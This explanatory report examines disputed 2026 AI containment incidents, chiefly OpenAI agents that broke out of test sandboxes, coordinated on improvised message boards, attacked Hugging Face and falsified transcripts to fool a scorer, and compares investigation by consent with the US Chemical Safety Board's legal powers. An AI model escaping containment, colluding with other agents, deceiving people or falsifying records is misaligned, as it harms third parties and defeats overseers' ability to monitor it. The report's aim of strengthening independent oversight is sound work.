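# Designing independent investigators for disputed frontier AI incidents

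## What is an AI containment failure, and what do people dispute about one?

An AI containment failure is an event in which an AI model acts outside the technical limits its developer set, for example by reaching outside computers from a closed test. Researchers had worried about such events for years. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. All three are frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable models. Most of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from the labs, the victims, or volunteers and reporters who found traces on the open web. No public body had both the legal mandate and the expertise to establish what happened. Other dangerous industries have such bodies. In the United States, one federal board investigates chemical accidents and another investigates transport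 accidents, including pipeline accidents. Their powers and failures are a guide to how an equivalent for AI might work.

### The basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. One set of weights can power thousands of agents at once, each on its own task, so "the model attacked the company" may refer to one agent or many.

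Each run can leave a transcript, which records the agent's actions and, if the lab keeps it, the agent's chain of thought (the text a model writes before it acts or answers). An investigator can use a transcript roughly as a crash investigator uses a flight recorder. The chain of thought needs careful interpretation because it can omit what actually drove the action.

Before releasing an agent, labs test it, often in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer from which the agent should be able to reach only what the testers allow. In tests of hacking skill, the testers tell the agent to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". They usually switch off the public product's safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. If containment fails during such a test, an agent with few safeguards and instructions to attack has access to the internet.

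### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI is an interested party, but Hugging Face's own findings support its account where the two overlap.

Many agents in OpenAI's sandboxes had no open internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on this service asking other agents for it. Others found notes there and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and also noticed the forbidden internet access. According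 to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or its implications.

A second warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued for another week, until heavy agent traffic knocked out the service late on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, found signs of the takeover, took the service offline and preserved its storage. It then rebuilt the service with tighter access, and the rebuild also wiped the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

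Agents regained internet access within about a day, and on 8 July they set up a new board. Some had got stuck on ExploitGym tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. On 10 July one agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed in a public dataset. From 11 July agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers, and in under 13 hours they expanded their access from one machine to administrator-level control across several clusters. By the end of 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, with a smaller part carried out by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

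Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems prompted the inquiry that led back to ExploitGym. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

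OpenAI had the agents' files and Hugging Face had the record of the attack, so neither company could have made that connection as firmly alone. They could match the two only because both had kept their evidence and were willing to compare it.

### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reports three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that runs such tests. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

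Meta's case also involved Irregular. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 got internet access through a misconfiguration and exploited a flaw in a third party's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Willison's running list of such cases (2026). Google had known since July and confirmed the break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

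The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reports a claim by an outside firm, the US research company Frontier Security, that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had got out of a test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had built the environment. AISI also had an incident of its own. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems, then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get a volunteer programmer to accept harmful code and invented a second person to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and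 AISI knew of no resulting harm.

### Did containment fail at all?

An incident is disputed when the lab and others disagree about whether it occurred, how far it went or what caused it. People who seem to disagree about one of these questions are often talking about another, so it helps to treat the three separately.

Anthropic's case shows that "limit" can be read in two ways. The company says that Claude never deliberately tried to escape, because the path to the internet was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. Claude crossed no limit if the word means the barrier the lab actually built, but if it means the barrier the lab believed it had built and told the model about, containment failed in all three incidents. The second reading seems better for an investigator, since a lab that wrongly believes its test is isolated has a safety problem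 whether or not the model had to break through a barrier.

OpenAI had called its environment highly isolated. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed. In AISI's case, the agents had no network limit to break, because AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave them open internet access. They still targeted real people. A body with authority only over "escapes" could not have investigated that incident.

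Sometimes it is unclear whether the reported event happened. The claim about Kimi K3 relied on the word of the firm making the claim, and neither Moonshot nor AISI had commented when The Star published *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026).

### How far did it go?

The public account of what OpenAI's agents did changed repeatedly. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described an attack on Hugging Face by GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it amended the statement to say that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In early August OpenAI researchers said that agents had also broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging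 Face* (2026) reported. The technical report of 26 August was the first to disclose the late-May observation and the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. It also disclosed that on 19 July agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, inside OpenAI's own cloud systems.

Until September, the additions came mostly from OpenAI, and some were what forensic work produces over five weeks. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents had used it from May as a message board to swap ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said that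 attempts to widen the internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false, and said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report.

Within days, other investigators had found more sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed findings from six individuals or groups, who matched strings of text, usernames and oddly specific research questions across sites. One counted 18 new sites and another 23, and all agreed there were more than ten. Reuters could not verify each claim. A report on a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, followed soon after. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation confirmed that OpenAI's agents had been active on its sites too.

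OpenAI answered that its review had found nothing else matching the Hugging Face attack in severity or scale. That may well be right, and it does not conflict with the researchers' findings, since they counted sites and did not claim a second attack of that size. There is also disagreement about how severe the other activity was. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London judged that the agents' tampering with the German wiki amounted to attempted hacking, OpenAI disagreed, and Reuters described the activity on the later sites as closer to spam. Outsiders can count only the traces that agents left in public, because OpenAI holds the transcripts that would show what the agents did elsewhere.

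### Why did it happen?

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to training and test design. It says that training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that its agents rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also says it ran the test without its usual safeguards or the chain-of-thought monitoring it used elsewhere.

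Senator Josh Hawley looked at the same events and saw a management failure. He called it reckless to go on testing after staff had detected the problem, and in September he sent OpenAI 16 questions. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* picks out what OpenAI's long chronology leaves open: who authorised the restart, why, and where the late-May observation went. (The article dates the restart to 8 July, a day later than OpenAI does.)

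Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to a failure of test set-up than of alignment, because Claude believed it was inside a simulation. Its own evidence fits this explanation better in some runs than in others. In the four runs that hit one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but never stopped for that reason. One event can have several causes, and how to weigh them is a separate problem of method.

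### What a safety investigation is

A safety investigation is meant to find the causes of an event and prevent a recurrence, not to punish anyone or award damages. Investigators work backwards from the event through the technical systems and decisions involved. In OpenAI's case, they would ask what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, what the rules required them to do, and whether the next person in that role would do the same.

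A regulator asks the narrower question of whether the company broke a rule. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two. The state laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell well short of those thresholds, but an incident can still need explaining even if it breaks no reporting rule.

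Criminal prosecutors have to prove that a person or company is guilty, which often depends on what they knew. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime when someone does it knowingly, which is hard to apply to an attack that no human ordered. The threat of prosecution also gives the people who know most about an incident good reason not to talk. State law officers can still compel evidence, but they are looking for violations of law. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records or testify, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

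A civil suit serves the party that brings it. It can force the disclosure of documents, but the two sides choose which facts to dispute and may settle before a court rules on any of them. It also needs a willing plaintiff, and Hugging Face may not be willing to sue, since its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

An audit checks a company's practices against a standard, normally without waiting for an accident. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) back a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether labs' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Such an auditor might have spotted the weak package service in spring. Explaining why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July is a different job that requires someone who can question the people who made the decision.

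## What could outside researchers establish about the OpenAI incident?

OpenAI let in three outside researchers that summer, but nobody asked them to explain the restart of 7 July. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for catastrophic risks, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned about the agents. They published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen in advance. No law obliged OpenAI to give them access, so their inquiry is a test of investigation by consent, in which a lab chooses to admit outsiders and negotiates what they may examine.

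### What OpenAI agreed to

The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and the researchers started that evening. The plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, so they had six days on site. METR took no fee, which is its standing policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. It valued those computing credits at about $400,000.

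The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release or only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, contribute to the misbehaviour?

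OpenAI asked for the seventh. All of them concern the agents or the test, not what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. The agreement also ruled out any judgement on the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned fixes.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. That left out the message boards agents had been using in training since May, and what agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

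OpenAI gave the outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought intact, plus a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask staff to compile each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

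OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published text. The researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they negotiated wording to mark where information was missing. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that mattered to their conclusions. The redactions covered some quantities and some background on how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

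The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also limited the public version to thirty of these quotations, so it paraphrases the rest. OpenAI commented on four successive drafts, and its comments covered more than confidential information. The researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

### What METR had asked for the day before

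On 28 July, one day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, then trace the behaviour back to its origins in training. METR wanted independent researchers to lead this work or at least review it in depth. The proposal is a useful standard for judging the agreement because METR set out what a full investigation needs just before accepting a smaller one.

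| METR's proposal of 28 July | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions | Covered |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Covered |
| Whether agents deceived people or colluded | Covered |
| Whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern | Excluded |
| Whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Excluded |
| How the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it | Excluded |
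| Access to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI selected |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |

According to The Decoder, METR had expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and thought a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The six days on site fit the narrower kind of inquiry reasonably well.

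The exclusions still cover the topics that matter most for preventing a repeat. For example, Wijk and colleagues asked why agents took orders from other agents on the message board. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have explained the behavior. Wijk and colleagues recorded the remark but did not investigate it, because training was out of scope.

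### What the agents had been doing

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. But one agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of those assignments.

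The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Press accounts had described the attack as a hunt for the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, and had confirmed it within hours of finding each other. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to go through their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong route. Most of the work on the board went into fooling that scorer.

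OpenAI had never implemented the check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

The evidence on motive is weaker than the headcounts. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, so most agents got both labels. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely. The scorer was probably the main draw, but a second team with more time might well report a different split.

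Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few held back from particular steps, and one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The findings about concealment matter more for anyone planning to rely on transcripts. Agents successfully falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' stated reason was always to deceive the scorer rather than people. But a more skilful falsification would be harder to spot, and the researchers say they may have missed some.

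The answer to the seventh question, OpenAI's own, was yes. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test requires, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

One event within the agreed scope remains unexplained. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including every leading coordinator of the attack that the researchers had identified. The researchers suspect that an outside process shut the agents down. The cause affects how much credit anyone deserves for ending the attack, because activity had already dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's systems presumably contain the explanation, and an investigator with the power to demand it would have done so.

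### How the third visit changed the account

The inquiry nearly produced a much weaker report because the researchers at first received only part of the evidence. On their first visit, they started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI later explained that it had assembled these transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like that finds agents breaking in but can easily miss the ones that planned, recruited or built tools.

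On 3 August the researchers sent OpenAI a list of broader data that would let them check whether they had seen everything relevant. They offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap in print. OpenAI chose that option, saying that reconstructing the full data would take substantial extra time. The draft the researchers submitted on 7 August warned that their transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the researchers' check on a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited them to return.

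For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for transcripts of ExploitGym agents that had touched the main message board, and found 1,196. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for nearly all the rest. They concluded from this that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

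Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that Greenblatt later wrote that the researchers' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on that last visit. Some of the corrections were basic. The researchers had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in a project, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one handing out assignments. They didn't discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

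OpenAI deserves some credit because it checked an unwelcome criticism, found it correct and supplied better data. But under the original plan, the researchers would have stopped after two days, having seen less than a third of the attack and without learning of the falsified records. Their main leverage seems to have been their freedom to say publicly what information they lacked. That works on a lab that cares how the report will look, but it would do little against one that had already decided to accept an incomplete report.

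The limit on dates weakened what Wijk and colleagues could conclude about events within the agreed period, and more transcripts from that period would not have solved the problem. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of systems that would probably have let them edit or delete messages on it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they could not check because the transcripts from those later days were outside the period OpenAI had set.

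The three researchers also had only six days, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than they could read. They handed most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". In one case Sol summarised an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The researchers noticed no outright lies, but they were not confident they would have caught any.

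### The argument over consent

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected outsiders and accept that there may have been legitimate reasons for the narrow scope. They object that the company that built the model, with money and reputation at stake, chose the investigators and what they saw, and also decides what to do about the findings. Nothing requires the next lab to bring in outside investigators at all.

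METR says that bringing researchers in early was very valuable and set an excellent precedent. This view has considerable merit. Because OpenAI's internal investigation was still under way, the outside researchers could question people working on the same evidence, whom they found forthcoming, and request new data as understanding of the incident changed. The result came out less than a month after the agreement, when no public body could have produced anything comparable.

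The outside report also added a great deal to what OpenAI disclosed about itself. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by OpenAI's report, which he thought mostly confirmed known facts and showed little reflection on decisions or safety culture. He found the outside report far more revealing. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. The outside report does not print the prompt either, but it describes the relevant part. OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness in its target and that it would fail if it used another. The agents' behavior therefore cannot be excused as a misunderstanding of a vague task.

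However, the outside report could not explain the decisions and safety culture that thezvi asked about. None of the seven questions covered them, so only OpenAI had examined how it managed the incident.

The most telling evidence against the arrangement is a footnote by the investigators themselves. Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with labs, and that they were aware their report might give labs a reason not to invite outsiders after future incidents. They say this awareness affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

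Disclosing the worry about future access was honest, but readers cannot tell which passages it affected. The report describes hundreds of agents attacking another company and falsifying records, and it lists its own gaps at length, so if the worry did any damage, it was probably more to tone and emphasis than to the facts. The larger risk is that an investigator will not press some questions at the start, when the lab can still refuse the whole investigation. METR proposed three topics that the agreement left out, and nobody outside the negotiation knows whether it argued for them.

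METR's staff do not claim that consent is enough. In a post that Jackson and Ford quote, Cotra wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering to share data or bring in investigators. So the two sides disagree less than it first appears. METR defends its inquiry as much better than having only OpenAI's word, which it plainly was, and the critics object to treating it as a sufficient response to an attack of this size.

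Whether the OpenAI inquiry set a good precedent depends on the terms that labs offer next, and the first sign was encouraging. In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its own three incidents. METR would get transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees would be allowed to share confidential information. The work would run for eight weeks, compared with six days for the OpenAI inquiry. These terms address two of the main complaints about that inquiry, the narrow range of dates it covered and the lack of time, although any extension still needs Anthropic's agreement.

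METR's other work with Anthropic that autumn shows how much the terms can vary, even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that this had happened, so readers know that they are taking those conclusions largely on trust.

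## How does the US Chemical Safety Board investigate, and what limits it?

METR could read only what OpenAI agreed to show it, but the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) can investigate without a company's consent. When a chemical release kills someone, CSB investigators may enter the plant, question witnesses under oath and demand documents. They cannot fine anyone or order repairs. Congress created the board in 1990 and modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The CSB started work in 1998 and has since had to defend its powers in court and argue in Congress against being abolished.

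### The mandate

Almost all of the Chemical Safety Board's authority comes from one paragraph of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6), which the board's *Legislative Authority* page reproduces in full. The board must investigate, and report to the public, "the facts, conditions, and circumstances and the cause or probable cause" of any accidental release that results in a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. An accidental release is an unexpected emission of a dangerous substance into the open air from a "stationary source", such as a factory or a refinery. Companies have disputed the meaning of several of these terms in court.

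Two other agencies write and enforce the federal rules for chemical plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers releases that threaten the public and the environment, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, covers worker safety. Congress made the board independent of both agencies, so neither may direct the board's staff. No agency or court may review its reports, and no official may require it to clear its testimony or budget requests before sending them to Congress.

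The separation matters because regulators are sometimes part of the explanation for an accident. If an inspector missed a corroded pipe, or the rules never covered it, the regulator has a reason to look elsewhere for the cause. The UK's AISI was in a similar position in summer 2026, when it had to explain how agents in its own tests came to target real people.

The board cannot enforce anything, so it makes recommendations. When it addresses one to the head of the EPA or the Secretary of Labor, that official must respond in writing within 180 days, saying whether they will act and giving reasons if they refuse. They may refuse, but people can then consult their dated explanation after the next accident. The board also sends recommendations to companies, trade bodies and unions, but Congress did not require them to reply.

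### Getting in and getting answers

After an accident, investigators may enter the site once they show their credentials and a written notice. They may inspect records, equipment and controls, and take samples. The board may also subpoena testimony and evidence, and order anyone who makes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a set date. It can also use the EPA's information-gathering powers.

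The board's right of entry covers the property where the release occurred. That rule is easy to apply when a tank bursts, but it would fit the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents ran on OpenAI's systems and caused damage on someone else's.

A company can ask the board to keep a record confidential by showing that publication would probably substantially harm its competitive position. The board and Congress can still see the record. Some companies have tried other ways to keep information secret, as Bayer CropScience did after a fatal explosion in 2008.

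Investigators also have to find out that an accident has happened. Congress told the board in 1990 to write a reporting rule, but the board did not issue one until 2020, after a federal court ordered it to. Under the rule, 40 CFR Part 1604, the owner or operator of a plant must report an accidental release within eight hours if it causes a death, an injury requiring hospital admission, or at least $1 million in property damage. A company that has already called the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, can give the board the reference number instead. Failing to report is unlawful, but the board cannot enforce the rule itself and must rely on the EPA to do so.

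The company must report once the harm crosses a threshold, even if it does not yet know the cause. The $1 million threshold is low, a thousandth of the $1 billion at which the California and New York laws on frontier AI require a report. The board receives far more reports than it can investigate, so it chooses among them.

The board cannot enforce any of these powers itself. If a company ignores a subpoena, government lawyers have to ask a federal district court to enforce it, and the company can appeal if it loses. Two such disputes reached the appeals courts, one over whether the board could investigate the accident at all and the other over how much evidence it could demand.

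### Transocean and the meaning of "stationary"

On 20 April 2010 a blowout and explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started a vast oil spill. The board sent Transocean, which operated the rig, five subpoenas for written answers and records, including documents from the company's internal investigation. Transocean did not fully comply, and argued that the board had no authority over the accident.

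Its first argument was that the rig could not be a "stationary source" because it floated, it could propel itself, and courts had long treated rigs of this kind as vessels under maritime law. Even during drilling, the rig's thrusters ran constantly to hold it over the well.

Transocean also argued that the CSB had no authority over the accident because Congress had barred it from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". Transocean read the words after the comma as describing all marine oil spills, so that the CSB could investigate none of them. Even if the bar covered only spills that the NTSB was authorized to investigate, it argued, the NTSB had authority here because the accident was a catastrophe involving a vessel.

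The government replied that the board was investigating the gas that escaped into the air before the oil spill. It also argued that the whole drilling installation, from the rig down to the wellhead, stayed in one place.

The Fifth Circuit ruled two to one for the board. Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, wrote for the majority that the Clean Air Act has its own definition of a stationary source, which includes "installations" and "stationary activities", so the maritime cases did not decide the question. The rig had been at the site for about two months, and 5,000 feet of drill pipe connected it to the wellhead. He read the disputed "which" as "that", so the board could investigate any marine spill outside the NTSB's authority. The NTSB had no authority over this accident because the rig was not transporting anyone or anything when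 the well blew out.

Judge Jones dissented, saying that calling a vessel a stationary source was "like holding a pig is a pony". She pointed out that a hovering helicopter also stays in one place, but nobody would call it stationary. She also objected that the board's authority would now depend on detailed facts about each machine.

The majority's reading served the law's purpose better, since somebody had to examine the gas release and the NTSB had no authority to do so. But as Jones recognized, when an investigator's authority depends on a physical description, companies can litigate whether each new kind of machine fits it. An investigator of AI incidents would have the same problem if its authority depended on whether a model had "escaped", and Anthropic has already argued that Claude never tried to escape.

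Transocean lost, but its challenge caused a long delay. The board had served the subpoenas in 2010 and 2011, and a district judge ordered compliance in March 2013 (Moure-Eraso, *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*, 2014). In July 2013, the appeals court refused Transocean's request to put that order on hold during its appeal, by which time the company had resisted for nearly three years (ISHN, *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB*, 2013). The ruling on the board's authority came in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. The board published the last volumes of its Macondo report in 2016.

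### Exxon Mobil and the acid that did not leak

The second dispute began with an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, on 18 February 2015. The explosion injured four workers and threw a 40-ton piece of debris about 100 feet. The debris landed within five feet of a tank of modified hydrofluoric acid, which is highly corrosive and toxic, but no acid escaped.

The board sent ExxonMobil seven subpoenas with 380 requests. The company produced 65 witnesses and nearly 137,000 pages of documents, but it refused 56 of the requests. In November 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California enforced about half of the refused requests (*U.S. v. Exxon Mobil Oil Corp*, 2017). The board appealed over only five of the rest, all about the acid or the unit that held it. The board wanted 15 years of risk assessments, the names of the acid's suppliers, studies of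 how well the modified acid resisted turning to vapour, the amount and concentration in the tanks that day, and records on the dangers of the unit's location.

ExxonMobil argued that these papers concerned an accident that had not happened, because the acid had not helped cause the explosion and the explosion had not damaged the acid unit. The company also pointed out that Congress had given the board a separate power to study potential releases, without letting it issue subpoenas for that purpose. It said this separate power would be pointless if the board could demand evidence about a possible acid leak by calling the leak part of an explosion.

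The board answered that the threat to the tank was one of the "circumstances" of the explosion. The Ninth Circuit agreed unanimously in *United States of America v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* in December 2019. The three judges reasoned that Congress had listed "facts, conditions, and circumstances" separately from "cause", so those words had to cover more than what led to the release. They wrote that the board should also look at an accident's effects and the harm a similar one might do. They reversed the district court's ruling on all five requests and sent the case back.

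The judges noted in a footnote that if there had been only a potential release, the board could have studied the danger but could not have used subpoenas. The board can therefore subpoena evidence about a near miss only when it happens alongside an actual release. Otherwise, the company decides what to share.

Under the same rule, once agents had attacked Hugging Face, an investigator with the CSB's powers could have demanded everything about the June takeover of the package service, as a circumstance of the attack. On 27 June, when OpenAI staff decided to let the test continue and there was still time to prevent the attack, the investigator could have requested that information but not required anyone to provide it.

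ExxonMobil's resistance also caused years of delay. The appeal ruling came almost five years after the explosion, and by then the board had already published its 2017 report without the disputed records on the acid.

### Longview, from the first day to the laboratory

Most investigations don't involve an appeals court. One now under way shows the usual procedure. On 26 May 2026, a tank at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, burst and released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot caustic liquid used to break down wood into pulp. Eleven workers died. The Chemical Safety Board (2026) opened an investigation the next day and sent a team to the mill.

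Three months later, the Chemical Safety Board published its first findings in *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026). Investigators had reconstructed the morning from the mill's operations. A fault elsewhere in the mill stopped the flow out of the tank at about 4:08, but liquid kept flowing in, and by 6:22 the tank was about 90% full. Workers were arriving for morning meetings in the maintenance shops around the courtyard where the tank stood. A former engineer told the board that the tank was there because "that was the available area". The tank had no outer barrier to catch a spill.

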